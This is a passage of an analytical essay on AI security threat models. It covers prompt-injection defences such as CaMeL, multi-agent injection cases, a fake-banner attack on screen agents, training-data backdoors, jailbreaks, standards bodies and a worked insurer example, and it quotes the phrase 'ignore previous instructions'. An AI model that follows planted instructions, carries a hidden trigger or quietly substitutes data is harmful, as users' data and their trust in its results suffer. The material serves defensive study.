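| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% |

The average loss was 21.6 percentage points. Most failures came from writing the program too early. A CaMeL agent can only follow the routes its planner wrote into the program, so it can't add a step when it finds something unexpected, as an ordinary agent can. With only 112 tasks, GPT-5.5's small loss could be due to chance, but the weakest model lost two thirds of its successes.

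The policy checks reduce task completion more. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a common test of prompt injection. With GPT-5.2, it completed 32 of 48 runs with the checks off and 18 with them on. Some of the lost tasks can't be done under a strict policy. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill described in a file, for example, the agent has to send money based on text that someone else wrote.

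Garby and colleagues built a different agent, Randori, that completed 36 of the 48 runs with its checks on. Before reading anything from outside, its planner can mark certain data as trusted for a certain purpose. Attackers succeeded in only 2 of the 1,296 runs they attacked. In both, the user had told the agent to pay according to a file, and the attacker had replaced the file.

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar trade-off across all of AgentDojo. An adapted version of CaMeL let through none of 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. Both comparisons come from people with a rival design, who had less reason to tune CaMeL well. Even so, the losses are much larger than the seven points McHugh and colleagues quoted, and a company should measure the loss on its own tasks.

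Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder still to secure, because the planner has to foresee every window that might appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), plans averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with 5 for AgentDojo. The agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. It also had a new weakness, because its plans included a line for closing cookie banners. An attacker could draw a fake banner inside an advertisement and get the agent to click on it without departing from its plan.

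### When one agent briefs another

CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a coordinating agent to send a coworker a summary of job applicants. A second agent read the applicant database, where the researchers had planted an instruction, and a third sent messages. The coordinator and the second agent correctly treated the planted text as data. But the coordinator then pasted the summary into its request to the third agent, whose planner treated the whole request as coming from its user. The third agent emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

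Each agent in the example was secure by itself. Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, any such hierarchy with more than one agent and at least one source of untrusted data can fail in this way. Their repair splits every request into two parts, one for instructions and one for data that the receiving planner can't see. In their tests, it stopped the remaining successful attacks but lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 points on average.

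The design reply answers much of the first argument because it can stop planted text from choosing new actions, though it does less about false content. But its methods are old ones from infrastructure security, so it doesn't clearly favour separate threat models. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter labelled values as secret only on lines it ran, so a line it skipped could leak a secret. Computer scientists described this kind of leak decades ago. An AI team working alone could easily miss it, though a web team would probably never have thought of splitting the model in two.

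### A small chance, many tries

The second argument is that a model's defences fail some of the time, while a proper repair to a database query works every time. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the probability p that a single attempt succeeds is 1%. The probability that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. With 500 attempts, the chance rises to 99%. An outsider can send 500 emails in an afternoon, so even a defence that stops 99 attacks in 100 is likely to fail against repeated attempts.

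Testing gives weaker evidence of security than it seems to. Suppose a team tries 300 attacks and none succeeds. The largest p consistent with this result at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p of just under 1%. So the 300 trials are barely enough to show that the defence is stronger than the one in the last paragraph. To show with the same confidence that p is below 0.01%, the team would need about 30,000 trials without a success.

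Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attacks on each model. Several scores were zero, for which they give an upper limit of 0.4% on the true success rate. At that rate, an attacker making 1,000 independent attempts would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. GPT-5.5 scored zero even without CaMeL, but they warn that the test's attacks may just have been too weak. The zeros for the repaired version of CaMeL deserve more trust because its design also gives a reason to expect the attacks to fail.

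A parameterised query needs far less testing because the millionth malicious search term fails for the same reason as the first, and an engineer can see why by reading the code. The database might have a bug, but an attacker can't get past the query just by making more attempts.

Real attempts on a model aren't independent, so the formula is only a guide. The table compares it with published results. The first two rows come from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5, as quoted by Schneier on Security, and the third comes from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, as reported by VentureBeat.

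| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | About 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | About 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Almost 100% |

The real figures are lower, probably because the tests mix easy situations with hard ones. Another hundred tries add little to the chance of success in a situation where the model almost never fails. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better, and published filters for injected text generally perform poorly against attackers who adapt to them.

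A model's vulnerability also depends on where a company uses it. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through the screen, safeguards only reduced attackers' success rate within 200 attempts to 57.1%. Cheaper models can also be easier to attack. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 30.4% of the time against GPT-5.6 Terra and 43.9% against GPT-5.6 Luna, compared with 20.0% for Sol. An infrastructure team might switch from Sol to Luna to save money and not think to repeat the security tests.

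One counterargument is that infrastructure teams have always dealt with chance. Suppose each of a company's 500 employees independently has a 1% chance of typing a password into a fake login page. The chance that at least one of them does is about 99%. Security teams assume this will happen rather than trying to train the risk down to zero, so they add a second login step, limit what each account can open and watch for odd behaviour. They can likewise assume that a model will sometimes fail and plan for it in the same way.

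The comparison between AI assistants and employees is useful but inexact. Employees differ from one another, while all their assistants may run on the same model, so an email that fools one assistant will probably fool many. An attacker can also buy a subscription and practise on the same model first, and those failed attempts won't appear in the company's logs. These differences change how a team should test and how far it can rely on seeing failed attempts, but they don't show that it needs a separate threat model document.

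### Attacks that break nothing

Some attacks on models involve no intrusion, such as poisoning text that a developer will later use for training. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

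Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and random gibberish. The aim was to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents in the training data, models of every size tested produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally otherwise. With 100 documents, the attack failed. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

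Souly and colleagues found that an attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models safer. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text didn't protect them. The same pattern held in fine-tuning, where finished models are trained further on a small set of examples. There, the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse.

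An attacker could plausibly get 250 pages onto the public web, but the study doesn't show that anyone can take over a leading commercial model this way. Leading models are much larger than 13 billion parameters, and gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach and to notice. In another test, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and more training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

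A company that buys the finished model can do little about any of this directly. It can't remove a false document from the model's training the way it can delete one from its retrieval index. Poisoning a model is a supply-chain attack, like the tampered release of LiteLLM, but a poisoned model would pass infrastructure teams' usual check. They compare the file with the version the developer published, and that version has the backdoor too. Limiting the tools and data that the model can reach still helps. If the company fine-tunes a model itself, it can also use ordinary access control to restrict who adds examples.

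Model extraction needs even less access. Someone asks a model many questions and trains another model on the answers, which copies much of the first model's ability without touching the server that holds it. The people behind some of the October 2026 break-ins apparently wanted answers for this purpose, but a paying customer could collect them too. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Claude Fable 5 has classifiers that flag requests connected with such copying. Depending on the settings, the model then refuses the request or passes it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8.

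For most companies, extraction is the provider's problem, but it becomes a company's own problem if it has trained a model on private records. Singh and colleagues list two related attacks that web security frameworks handle poorly: membership inference, which reveals whether a particular record was in the training data, and model inversion, which reconstructs some of that data. Limiting the number of questions per account slows all three attacks, but each question may look normal.

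The third case is a jailbreak by an employee or customer, who has logged in properly and might do nothing except type prompts. In its report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (two versions of the same model), Anthropic says reviewers found Mythos 5.1 somewhat easier to persuade than its predecessor when a user gave a harmful request a respectable purpose. For example, it was slightly more willing to speak as an extremist if the user called this a historical exercise. It also sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in the conversation.

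Most threat models already include attackers with authorised access, such as a salesperson who copies the customer list before joining a competitor. Jailbreaks differ in how a team decides that something has gone wrong. Whether the customer list left the company is a question of fact, but someone has to judge whether the text from a jailbreak is dangerous, and people can disagree. SecurityWeek reports that when a researcher claimed to have broken Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic examined the examples and disputed the claim. It said that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information available elsewhere.

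So this argument is partly right. A threat model organised around break-ins would miss all three attacks, but one organised around what the company wants to protect could include them if the people writing it know about them.

### Harm without an attacker

A model can also do damage when nobody is attacking it. It may give an employee the wrong notice period or do more than its task allows. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) makes the usual distinction by intent, where safety deals with accidental failures and security with deliberate ones. A threat model identifies the attackers a system needs protection from, and accidental failures involve none.

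*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) finds two other differences between safety and security. Safety concerns the whole system, including the people who use it, while security enforces boundaries that an owner has set, often around one component. Safety engineers can also stop when society accepts the remaining risk, at least until conditions change, but security staff can't, because an attacker will look for any weakness they left.

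That second difference affects how to read the figures above. A company may accept an assistant that accidentally gives a wrong answer once in 1,000 questions, but an attacker who can cause that wrong answer will choose which question gets it.

It makes more sense to decide whether accidental harm is a security matter by the damage than by the intent. When Together AI's coding agent put a credential into public code, customers' prompts leaked, and the company had to respond as it would to any other leak. Infrastructure teams already prepare for an administrator who deletes the wrong database, which is one reason they keep backups. A security plan should therefore cover an agent that exposes private data, corrupts records or shuts down a service by mistake, but not a mistaken summary, a biased recommendation or a bad reply to someone in distress, unless an attacker caused it. Singh and colleagues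 ran into the same limit when they matched OWASP's ten language-model risks to MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses and found an equivalent for every risk except misinformation.

Accidental harm can still depend on infrastructure when the threat model excludes it. Anthropic tested how Fable 5.1 handles long conversations about suicide and self-harm. It responded appropriately throughout the conversation in 60% of cases without a system prompt, and in 94% in Anthropic's own app, which has one. The samples were small, but Anthropic also said that updates to the app's system prompt had largely dealt with similar problems in the previous version. An intruder could put vulnerable users at risk just by deleting a stored prompt like this, even if those users were not attackers and never interacted with one.

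Security measures can also cause accidents. In several of Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, an agent couldn't find data for the machine or dates it had been given, so it returned data for a close match instead. CaMeL requires the agent in charge to write its program before seeing the returned data, so that agent could carry on without noticing the substitution. A security team that counted only blocked attacks would call the design a success even though the engineer had received the wrong readings.

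### Who would get the money?

The last argument is that if a company merges the two subjects, the larger and older one may take most of the budget, and its staff may treat the newer one as a variation on what they know. David C has noticed that many security professionals with experience of web applications misunderstand prompt injection because they assume it's like SQL injection. They may buy a filter that blocks phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and mark the problem as solved, even though an attacker can reword such phrases in endless ways.

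Some of the knowledge that infrastructure security teams lack has little to do with computing. The reviewers who judged Mythos 5.1's conversations, for example, were policy experts in subjects such as violent extremism and child safety. A firewall engineer can't do that work, and a security manager who has never needed such experts may not think to hire them.

*The Conscience Fallacy* cites Britain's AI Safety Institute as an example of one subject absorbing another. In 2025, Britain renamed it the AI Security Institute and directed it towards national security and crime. The example is weaker than it looks, because the institute then helped run the study of poisoned training data, a problem specific to AI.

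A company can share one threat model between infrastructure and AI security without merging their budgets. Keeping the threat models separate can also leave a small AI team unable to fix the problems it finds. The team may discover that a model follows instructions planted in text, but have no authority to block outgoing traffic or revoke the assistant's database rights, which are the measures most likely to help. Microsoft's AI red team, by contrast, is a specialist group that tests whole products.

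The argument is a prediction about managers, and it could prove right or wrong. David C's history of SQL injection is a reason to take it seriously. Security researchers described the attack in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, because developers had put databases behind most websites before they learned to protect them. SQL injection became rare after a decade of leaks led to better defaults. Prompt injection may have no equally complete fix, so a company needs people who understand the problem before it connects the assistant to anything valuable.

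## Do security standards treat them as one problem or two?

A company unsure whether AI security needs its own threat model can look at how standards bodies have handled the question. Most teams start a threat model from public lists of attacks, weaknesses and controls, so the way those lists divide the subject affects what a team thinks to check.

### OWASP's separate lists

OWASP has separate lists of the main risks to web applications, APIs, applications built on language models, and AI agents. In the third edition of the language-model list, published in early August 2026, prompt injection is still first, and excessive agency (giving a model more tools or permissions than it needs) rose from sixth to third.

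Invicti, which sells web security testing, explains the ranking in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). A vote among practitioners makes up three quarters of the weight, and the rest comes from a new check against 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. If OWASP had used the incidents alone, prompt injection wouldn't have made the top ten.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) quotes OWASP, which explains the low number of recorded exploits by saying that teams fight prompt injection so hard that "fewer clean exploits reach a public database". That may be true, but the number would also be low if attackers rarely used prompt injection. The databases may also be a poor measure of prompt injection, because they mostly record flaws in particular products.

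The ninth entry, vector and embedding weaknesses, comes closest to treating a data leak and a misled model as one problem. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* covers leaks between tenants, embedding inversion and poisoned documents under one heading, and the 2026 edition kept that scope. But OWASP grouped these risks by component, and it recommends separate fixes for the leaks and the poisoning.

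The 2025 edition also included *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*. It argues that the real risk is whatever makes disclosure harmful, such as a password in the prompt or a permission check that developers left to the model, rather than the disclosure itself. OWASP has since renamed the entry "hidden context exposure" and extended it to tool descriptions and retrieved policy text. Under both names, the entry covers someone reading the prompt but not someone rewriting it.

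OWASP published its list for agents in December 2025 and says more than 100 experts worked on it. According to Invicti, OWASP intends the language-model list for applications that use a model as a component, and the agent list for models that act with tools and memory. Many enterprise assistants need both lists.

OWASP keeps AI lists because the technology creates risks its older lists don't describe, but it doesn't expect anyone to use the AI lists alone. An appendix to the 2026 edition matches the ten risks to nine other frameworks, and OWASP (2026) announced a separate guide for connecting its AI advice to established security and compliance rules. In the same announcement, Steve Wilson, who founded the language-model list, recommends enforceable limits on what a manipulated model can reach, much as David C does.

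### MITRE's two catalogues of attacks

ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of what intruders do during break-ins, divides their behaviour into tactics (aims such as stealing passwords) and techniques (ways to achieve those aims). In 2020, MITRE created ATLAS, a similar catalogue for attacks on AI systems. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) write in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that traditional models remain essential but don't fully capture the attack paths that AI introduces.

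MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics, and 14 of them refer to a matching tactic in ATT&CK. The exceptions are gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it, for example by training a stand-in model to practise on. This suggests that attackers want much the same things from AI systems as from other systems, although the tactics match partly because MITRE gave ATLAS the same structure as ATT&CK. The two frameworks differ more in their techniques than in their tactics.

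A separate catalogue can also change faster. Cunningham and Dotter report that ATLAS now has monthly releases, and that the research phase ending in April 2026 added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. ATT&CK usually has two releases a year. But MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques among the main additions in ATT&CK version 20, which came out on 13 October. The two catalogues therefore overlap more than they did when ATLAS began.

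### NIST builds on what agencies already use

NIST is writing two sets of guidelines on AI security, and both extend general security guidelines. One of them, the Cyber AI Profile, applies the Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework lists results that any security programme should achieve, such as controlling access and detecting unusual events. NIST's draft of the profile, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), keeps the framework's headings.

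NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS)* builds on SP 800-53, its catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to one kind of system. NIST plans overlays for five uses: language-model assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. Their stated aim is to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability, as in the rest of infrastructure security.

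NIST chose this approach because its audience asked for it. Its *Cyber SI Profile* refers to discussions with "many in the cybersecurity community", and its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* cites workshop feedback. US federal agencies already have to use SP 800-53, so an overlay saves them from running a second programme. That is a good reason to extend SP 800-53, but it doesn't show that the existing controls are enough.

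NIST has not finished the profile or the overlays. Comments on the profile closed in January 2026, and NIST held more working sessions in the spring and is still reviewing the comments. The latest overlay text is a January outline for predictive AI, meaning models that score or classify things, so a company with a chat assistant has no overlay to follow yet. In October NIST renamed both projects because an executive order required agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The overlays are now called COSIS, and the profile is called the Cyber SI Profile.

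The people who write these documents don't seem to see separate catalogues and extensions as rivals. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) has nine authors, seven of them from MITRE. One of the seven, Marissa Dotter, also co-wrote the account of ATLAS above.

### Prompt injection in the weakness register

MITRE added prompt injection to its existing register of software weaknesses in November 2024. The entry, *CWE-1427*, covers applications that build prompts from outside data in a way that prevents the model from distinguishing that data from the developer's instructions. MITRE classifies it as a kind of command injection, in the same broad family as SQL injection.

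David C warns against this comparison, and some of the entry's advice shows why. MITRE rates cleaning the user's input as highly effective. That works for its first example, an application that expects two catalogue numbers and can reject anything else, but an assistant that reads contracts has no such pattern to check against. In another example, MITRE says that adding instructions not to reveal a secret "significantly" reduces the risk. Prompts with such instructions still leaked in Yang and colleagues' tests, which suggests that the instructions don't reduce it significantly. MITRE also recommends keeping secrets out of the prompt altogether.

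In several of the real cases listed under CWE-1427, prompt injection leads to an older kind of flaw. In one, an attacker uses prompt injection to make a service fetch any address, and MITRE lists both CWE-1427 and CWE-918, server-side request forgery. CWE can therefore record an attack that crosses from the model into the infrastructure, provided the analyst identifies both flaws.

CVE, the public catalogue of individual vulnerabilities, uses CWE numbers to label the cause of each flaw. In August, GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in a public vulnerability database, listed only 19 vulnerabilities under CWE-1427. In November, vuln.today's page of the same title listed 17, with an average severity of 6.7 out of 10 and none rated critical. One of the 17 concerns the order in which a building-control program loads its files, which seems unrelated to prompts.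 MITRE also warns in its notes that indirect prompt injection and jailbreaking may belong under other numbers. These counts are too small and unreliable to show how common prompt injection is.

### One flaw under every scheme

Suppose an assistant's server has an address for saving changes to the system prompt. Only the administrators' settings page is supposed to use it, but the developers forgot to require a login. Anyone who sends a correctly formed request can replace the prompt, and the assistant uses the new text from the next question on. The request doesn't let anyone read stored data.

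The table separates the missing login from its effect on the assistant.

| Scheme | The missing login | The changed assistant | Entries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP | "Broken authentication", on the list for programming interfaces | No exact entry on the language-model list; "agent goal hijack" on the agent list | Two, on different lists |
| ATT&CK and ATLAS | "Exploit public-facing application", in both | "Modify AI agent configuration", in ATLAS | Two, both available in ATLAS |
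| NIST SP 800-53 | Controls on access and on what people may do without a login | Controls on who may change a system and on detecting unauthorised changes | Several, in one catalogue |
| CWE | CWE-306, missing authentication for a critical function | No separate entry; CWE-1427 is a poor fit | One |
| CVE | One record if the assistant is a product; usually none if a company built it for itself | The same record | One or none |
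| CVSS (severity score) | Raises the score, because anyone can send the request | Appears only as a loss of integrity | One score |

CWE-1427 is a poor fit because the attacker's text is where the operator's instructions belong, and the model is designed to follow instructions placed there. Yet MITRE's entry also gives "prompt injection" as a name for attacks that modify prompts "whether due to this weakness or other weaknesses". One analyst could call this attack prompt injection while another files the flaw as a missing login, and both would be consistent with the entry.

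GCVE lists CVE-2026-46580, a flaw in the programming tool Eclipse Theia, under CWE-1427. Theia automatically loaded prompt templates from a project's folder, and these could override the system prompt of its AI agent. An attacker could put a malicious template in a shared project and wait for a developer to open the project. The underlying mistake was to trust the file, so an analyst might reasonably have chosen a different CWE number.

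The best match for the effect is MITRE's ATLAS technique *Modify AI Agent Configuration*, which covers changes to the system prompt and describes them as outlasting a single agent and affecting every agent that shares the configuration. But the technique's page in D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, doesn't yet link it to anything a defender would protect. The D3FEND page for CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, links to no defences either. An engineer who follows the cross-references from the attack won't find the remedies, which are a login, restricted database rights and a trustworthy copy of the prompt.

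### What the severity score leaves out

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw from 0 to 10. The current version, 4.0, relies on a lookup table, but many records still use version 3.1, whose formula is easier to follow:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for no loss, 0.22 for a low loss and 0.56 for a high one. The other four values describe how the attacker reaches the flaw, how difficult the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether a user has to do anything. The score is the sum of the two results, rounded up to one decimal place.

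The invented flaw is as easy to exploit as the formula allows, so its exploitability score is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.9. If the analyst rates the loss of integrity as high, the impact score is 6.42 × 0.56, or about 3.6. The total rounds up to 7.5, which is high severity. Other defensible judgements give very different scores.

| How the analyst sees the flaw | Score | Severity |
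|---|---|---|
| The attacker can change one piece of text, with limited effect | 5.3 | Medium |
| The attacker can do serious damage by changing it | 7.5 | High |
| The damage is serious, and it reaches a separate system outside the database's control | 8.6 | High |
| The damage is serious, and this company depends heavily on correct answers | 9.3 | Critical |

The 8.6 comes from a variant of the formula used when a flaw's effects spread beyond the component that contains it. An analyst would give 8.6 if they regarded the database and the assistant as two systems, but 7.5 if they regarded them as one. So the score depends partly on the analyst's answer to the question behind the convergence thesis.

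The 9.3 comes from an optional adjustment that each company makes for itself. Public records usually give only the unadjusted score, which is the same for an assistant that suggests lunch menus and one that advises on contracts. MITRE acknowledges a similar limit in CWE-1427, where it calls the consequences of the weakness "entirely contextual".

Even the adjusted score doesn't include how long a false prompt might go unnoticed or how many decisions employees have already based on it. OWASP's AI scoring system, AIVSS, starts from a CVSS score and adds factors such as an agent's autonomy and tools. The flaw would score higher under AIVSS for an agent that can make payments, but AIVSS also leaves out those two factors.

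### Two reporting duties in EU law

EU law differs in that a company's duty to report an intrusion depends mainly on the harm it did. Under Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company must report a personal-data breach to the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning about it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. A breach can be the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed limiting the duty to high-risk breaches and extending the deadline to 96 hours. This proposal is in a separate bill from the amendment to the AI Act.

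The AI Act's cybersecurity rule comes close to merging the two fields. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to "alter their use, outputs or performance". This applies whether the outsider uses a missing login or a planted document, and the article specifically mentions poisoned training data and deceptive inputs. The Cyber Resilience Act is the EU's security law for digital products. A high-risk AI product that meets its general security requirements can also count as meeting Article 15 if the maker shows that the product reaches the level of protection Article 15 requires, so one assessment can serve both laws.

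The AI Act's reporting duty is narrower. Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents, which include deaths and serious injuries, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. The usual deadline is 15 days, but it is 10 days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure.

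The 2026 amendment delayed the rules for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, the duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems has no practical effect. Since August 2025, the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

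The table shows how both reporting duties will apply to the hypothetical flaw once the high-risk rules are in force. In each row, the intruder makes the same kind of unauthenticated request and changes a stored prompt.

| Result of the edit | Report under the GDPR? | Report under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| A marketing assistant recommends a rival's product | No | No |
| A customer-service assistant gives strangers other customers' addresses | Yes, unless the risk to them is unlikely | No, because the assistant isn't high-risk |
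| An AI safety system ignores a fault in a water network and causes irreversible disruption | No, because no personal data is involved | Yes, within two days |
| A recruitment assistant rejects older applicants and sends their CVs to an outsider | Yes | Yes, because EU law forbids age discrimination in hiring |

In December 2026, every answer in the last column would be no. The third row also assumes that the system's provider has no equivalent reporting duty under another EU law. If it has one, the AI Act requires a report only for breaches of fundamental rights.

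The recruitment case would be harder to classify if the intruder changed the rejections but took no CVs. An applicant's score is personal data, and the GDPR counts unlawful alteration of personal data as a breach, so a lawyer could argue that the company had to report one. Another lawyer might answer that nobody had altered a correct score, because the assistant had produced a wrong one from the start.

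A company with no duty under either law may still have to report the intrusion under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive for important sectors such as energy, health and banking. NIS2 covers the integrity of services as well as data, so a rewritten prompt can be a reportable incident if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption or considerable damage. The company then has 24 hours to send a first warning. The intrusion into the marketing assistant in the first row would almost certainly not be serious enough to report.

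### Layers more than mergers

Official practice mostly layers AI security on top of infrastructure security. NIST does this explicitly, and MITRE does much the same by building ATLAS on ATT&CK's tactics. The CWE register goes further and merges the two. OWASP's lists keep the two most separate, though OWASP links its lists to the other standards. EU law classifies incidents by the harm they cause, so the boundary between infrastructure and AI has little effect on the classification.

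This is only modest evidence about how attacks work. For practical reasons, a standards body might extend a framework its readers already use even if AI needed something quite different. The arrangement also depends on teams reading the old lists along with the new ones. A team that checked its assistant only against OWASP's language-model list would find an entry about strangers reading its system prompt, but none about strangers rewriting it.

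## How would a team build and test a joint threat model?

To illustrate the method, suppose an insurer runs a claims assistant on its website. Customers upload photographs, invoices and letters about a claim. The assistant reads them, searches past claims for similar cases and tells the customer what to do next. It can also send links, for example to a form. Staff approve every payment. The insurer and all figures about it are invented.

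### Drawing the system

The infrastructure and AI teams start with one diagram and one list of what the insurer wants to protect. Microsoft's guidance on threat modelling for AI warns that teams often neglect assets such as correctness and users' trust, so the list should cover more than data:

- customers' claims, which include bank details and medical letters
- the correctness of the assistant's advice
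- the credentials for the database, the model provider and the link service
- the insurer's ability to keep handling claims

Next, the teams mark the trust boundaries, the points where data passes between parts that deserve different levels of trust. The two obvious ones are between the customer's browser and the server, and between the server and the database. The diagram also needs boundaries where the server adds uploaded text to the system prompt, where the model's answer reaches the program that sends links, and where the request leaves for the model provider. Microsoft treats prompt assembly as its own security boundary. It reports that many teams see AI systems fail more often in the gaps between components than at the obvious boundaries.

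Then the teams list every store that someone can write to.

| Store | Who should be able to change it | What a bad change could do |
|---|---|---|
| Claims records | Staff, and the server on a customer's behalf | Cause wrong decisions and payments |
| Prompt table, in the same database | Two administrators | Give every customer wrong advice |
| Uploaded documents | The customer who made the claim | Plant instructions for the model |
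| Index of past claims | The indexing software | Mislead the assistant about similar cases |
| Logs | The logging service | Hide what happened |

### Following each entry point

For each entry point, the teams ask what an outsider could reach next, and keep going until a control stops the attack or the attack reaches an asset.

| Entry point | Next steps | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaded document | The model follows planted text, searches other claims and puts the results in a link's address | Large leak |
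| Uploaded document | A forged invoice enters the index of past claims | Bad comparisons in later claims |
| Website's search page | A database flaw lets an intruder read claims | Large leak |
| Website's search page | The same flaw lets an intruder edit the system prompt | Harmful advice |
| Chat box | A customer gives someone else's claim number | Leak of one claim |
| Staff login | A thief uses a stolen password to export claims or edit the prompt | Either |
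| Model provider | A new version of the model resists planted text less well | A more likely leak |

Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026), in *MATRA*, recommend working backwards from possible losses. The team assesses how badly the business would suffer if each asset lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability, then builds an attack tree, a diagram of what an attacker would have to do to cause that loss. This keeps the team from spending days on harmless paths. But it covers only the losses someone thought to list, so it makes sense to work in both directions.

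### How likely is a large leak?

The teams then estimate how likely each step is in a given year:

| Step | Invented probability |
|---|---|
| Someone exploits the database flaw | 0.10 |
| Someone uploads a malicious document | 0.30 |
| The model follows it | 0.40 |
| The system allows the outbound link | 0.50 |
| The attacker, by either route, can reach a large share of the claims | 0.90 |

The document route needs three steps, each of which depends on the one before:

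0.30 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.06

If the two routes are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.90 × 0.94. A large leak needs at least one route to succeed and also needs broad access to the data:

0.90 × [1 − (0.90 × 0.94)] = 0.139

So the insurer has roughly a 14% chance of a large leak each year. The teams can now see how much each repair would help.

| Change | Yearly chance of a large leak |
|---|---|
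| None | 0.139 |
| Halve the model's compliance, from 0.40 to 0.20 | 0.114 |
| Remove the database flaw | 0.054 |
| Cut broad access from 0.90 to 0.10 | 0.015 |
| Remove the flaw and cut broad access | 0.006 |

Limiting access helps most because both routes depend on access. Fixing only one route leaves the other open. Even if the model never obeyed a planted instruction, there would still be a 9% chance of a leak through the database.

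The comparison is a little unfair, since it cuts broad access by eight ninths and the model's compliance by only half. But if the insurer halved each factor separately, halving broad access would still lower the chance of a leak the most, to 0.069, compared with 0.096 from halving the chance of a database attack and 0.114 from halving the model's compliance.

### What could reverse the result?

The most important assumption is that one limit applies to both routes. Suppose the insurer restricts which claims the assistant can open, but the search page still connects to the database with an account that can read everything. The chance of broad access then falls to 0.10 on the document route but stays at 0.90 on the database route. The chance of a large leak is about 0.095, so removing the flaw would be the better repair. To get the full benefit of the limit, the insurer has to enforce it in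 the database for every account.

How far the insurer cuts access also matters. An assistant that searches past claims needs some access to them, and staff may object if the assistant can no longer spot a repeated invoice. If the insurer can reduce broad access only to 0.40, the chance of a leak is 0.062, slightly higher than after removing the flaw. The two repairs give the same chance of a leak when broad access is reduced to about 0.35.

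The 0.40 for the model must be the chance that the model follows at least one of the year's malicious uploads. Because a persistent attacker can upload many, halving the model's failure rate on a single attempt may reduce the yearly figure by much less than half.

Whether the two routes are independent matters less. If the same attackers tried both, so that the document route succeeded only in years when the database route did, the chance of a large leak would be 0.09. If the two never succeeded in the same year, it would be 0.144. Limiting access is still the best single repair in either case.

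The table doesn't show how long each repair would take. An engineer might fix the database flaw in an afternoon, while new access rules for every account could take months. The insurer should fix the flaw first, even though the new rules would improve security more.

### Database flaw, edited prompt, harmful advice

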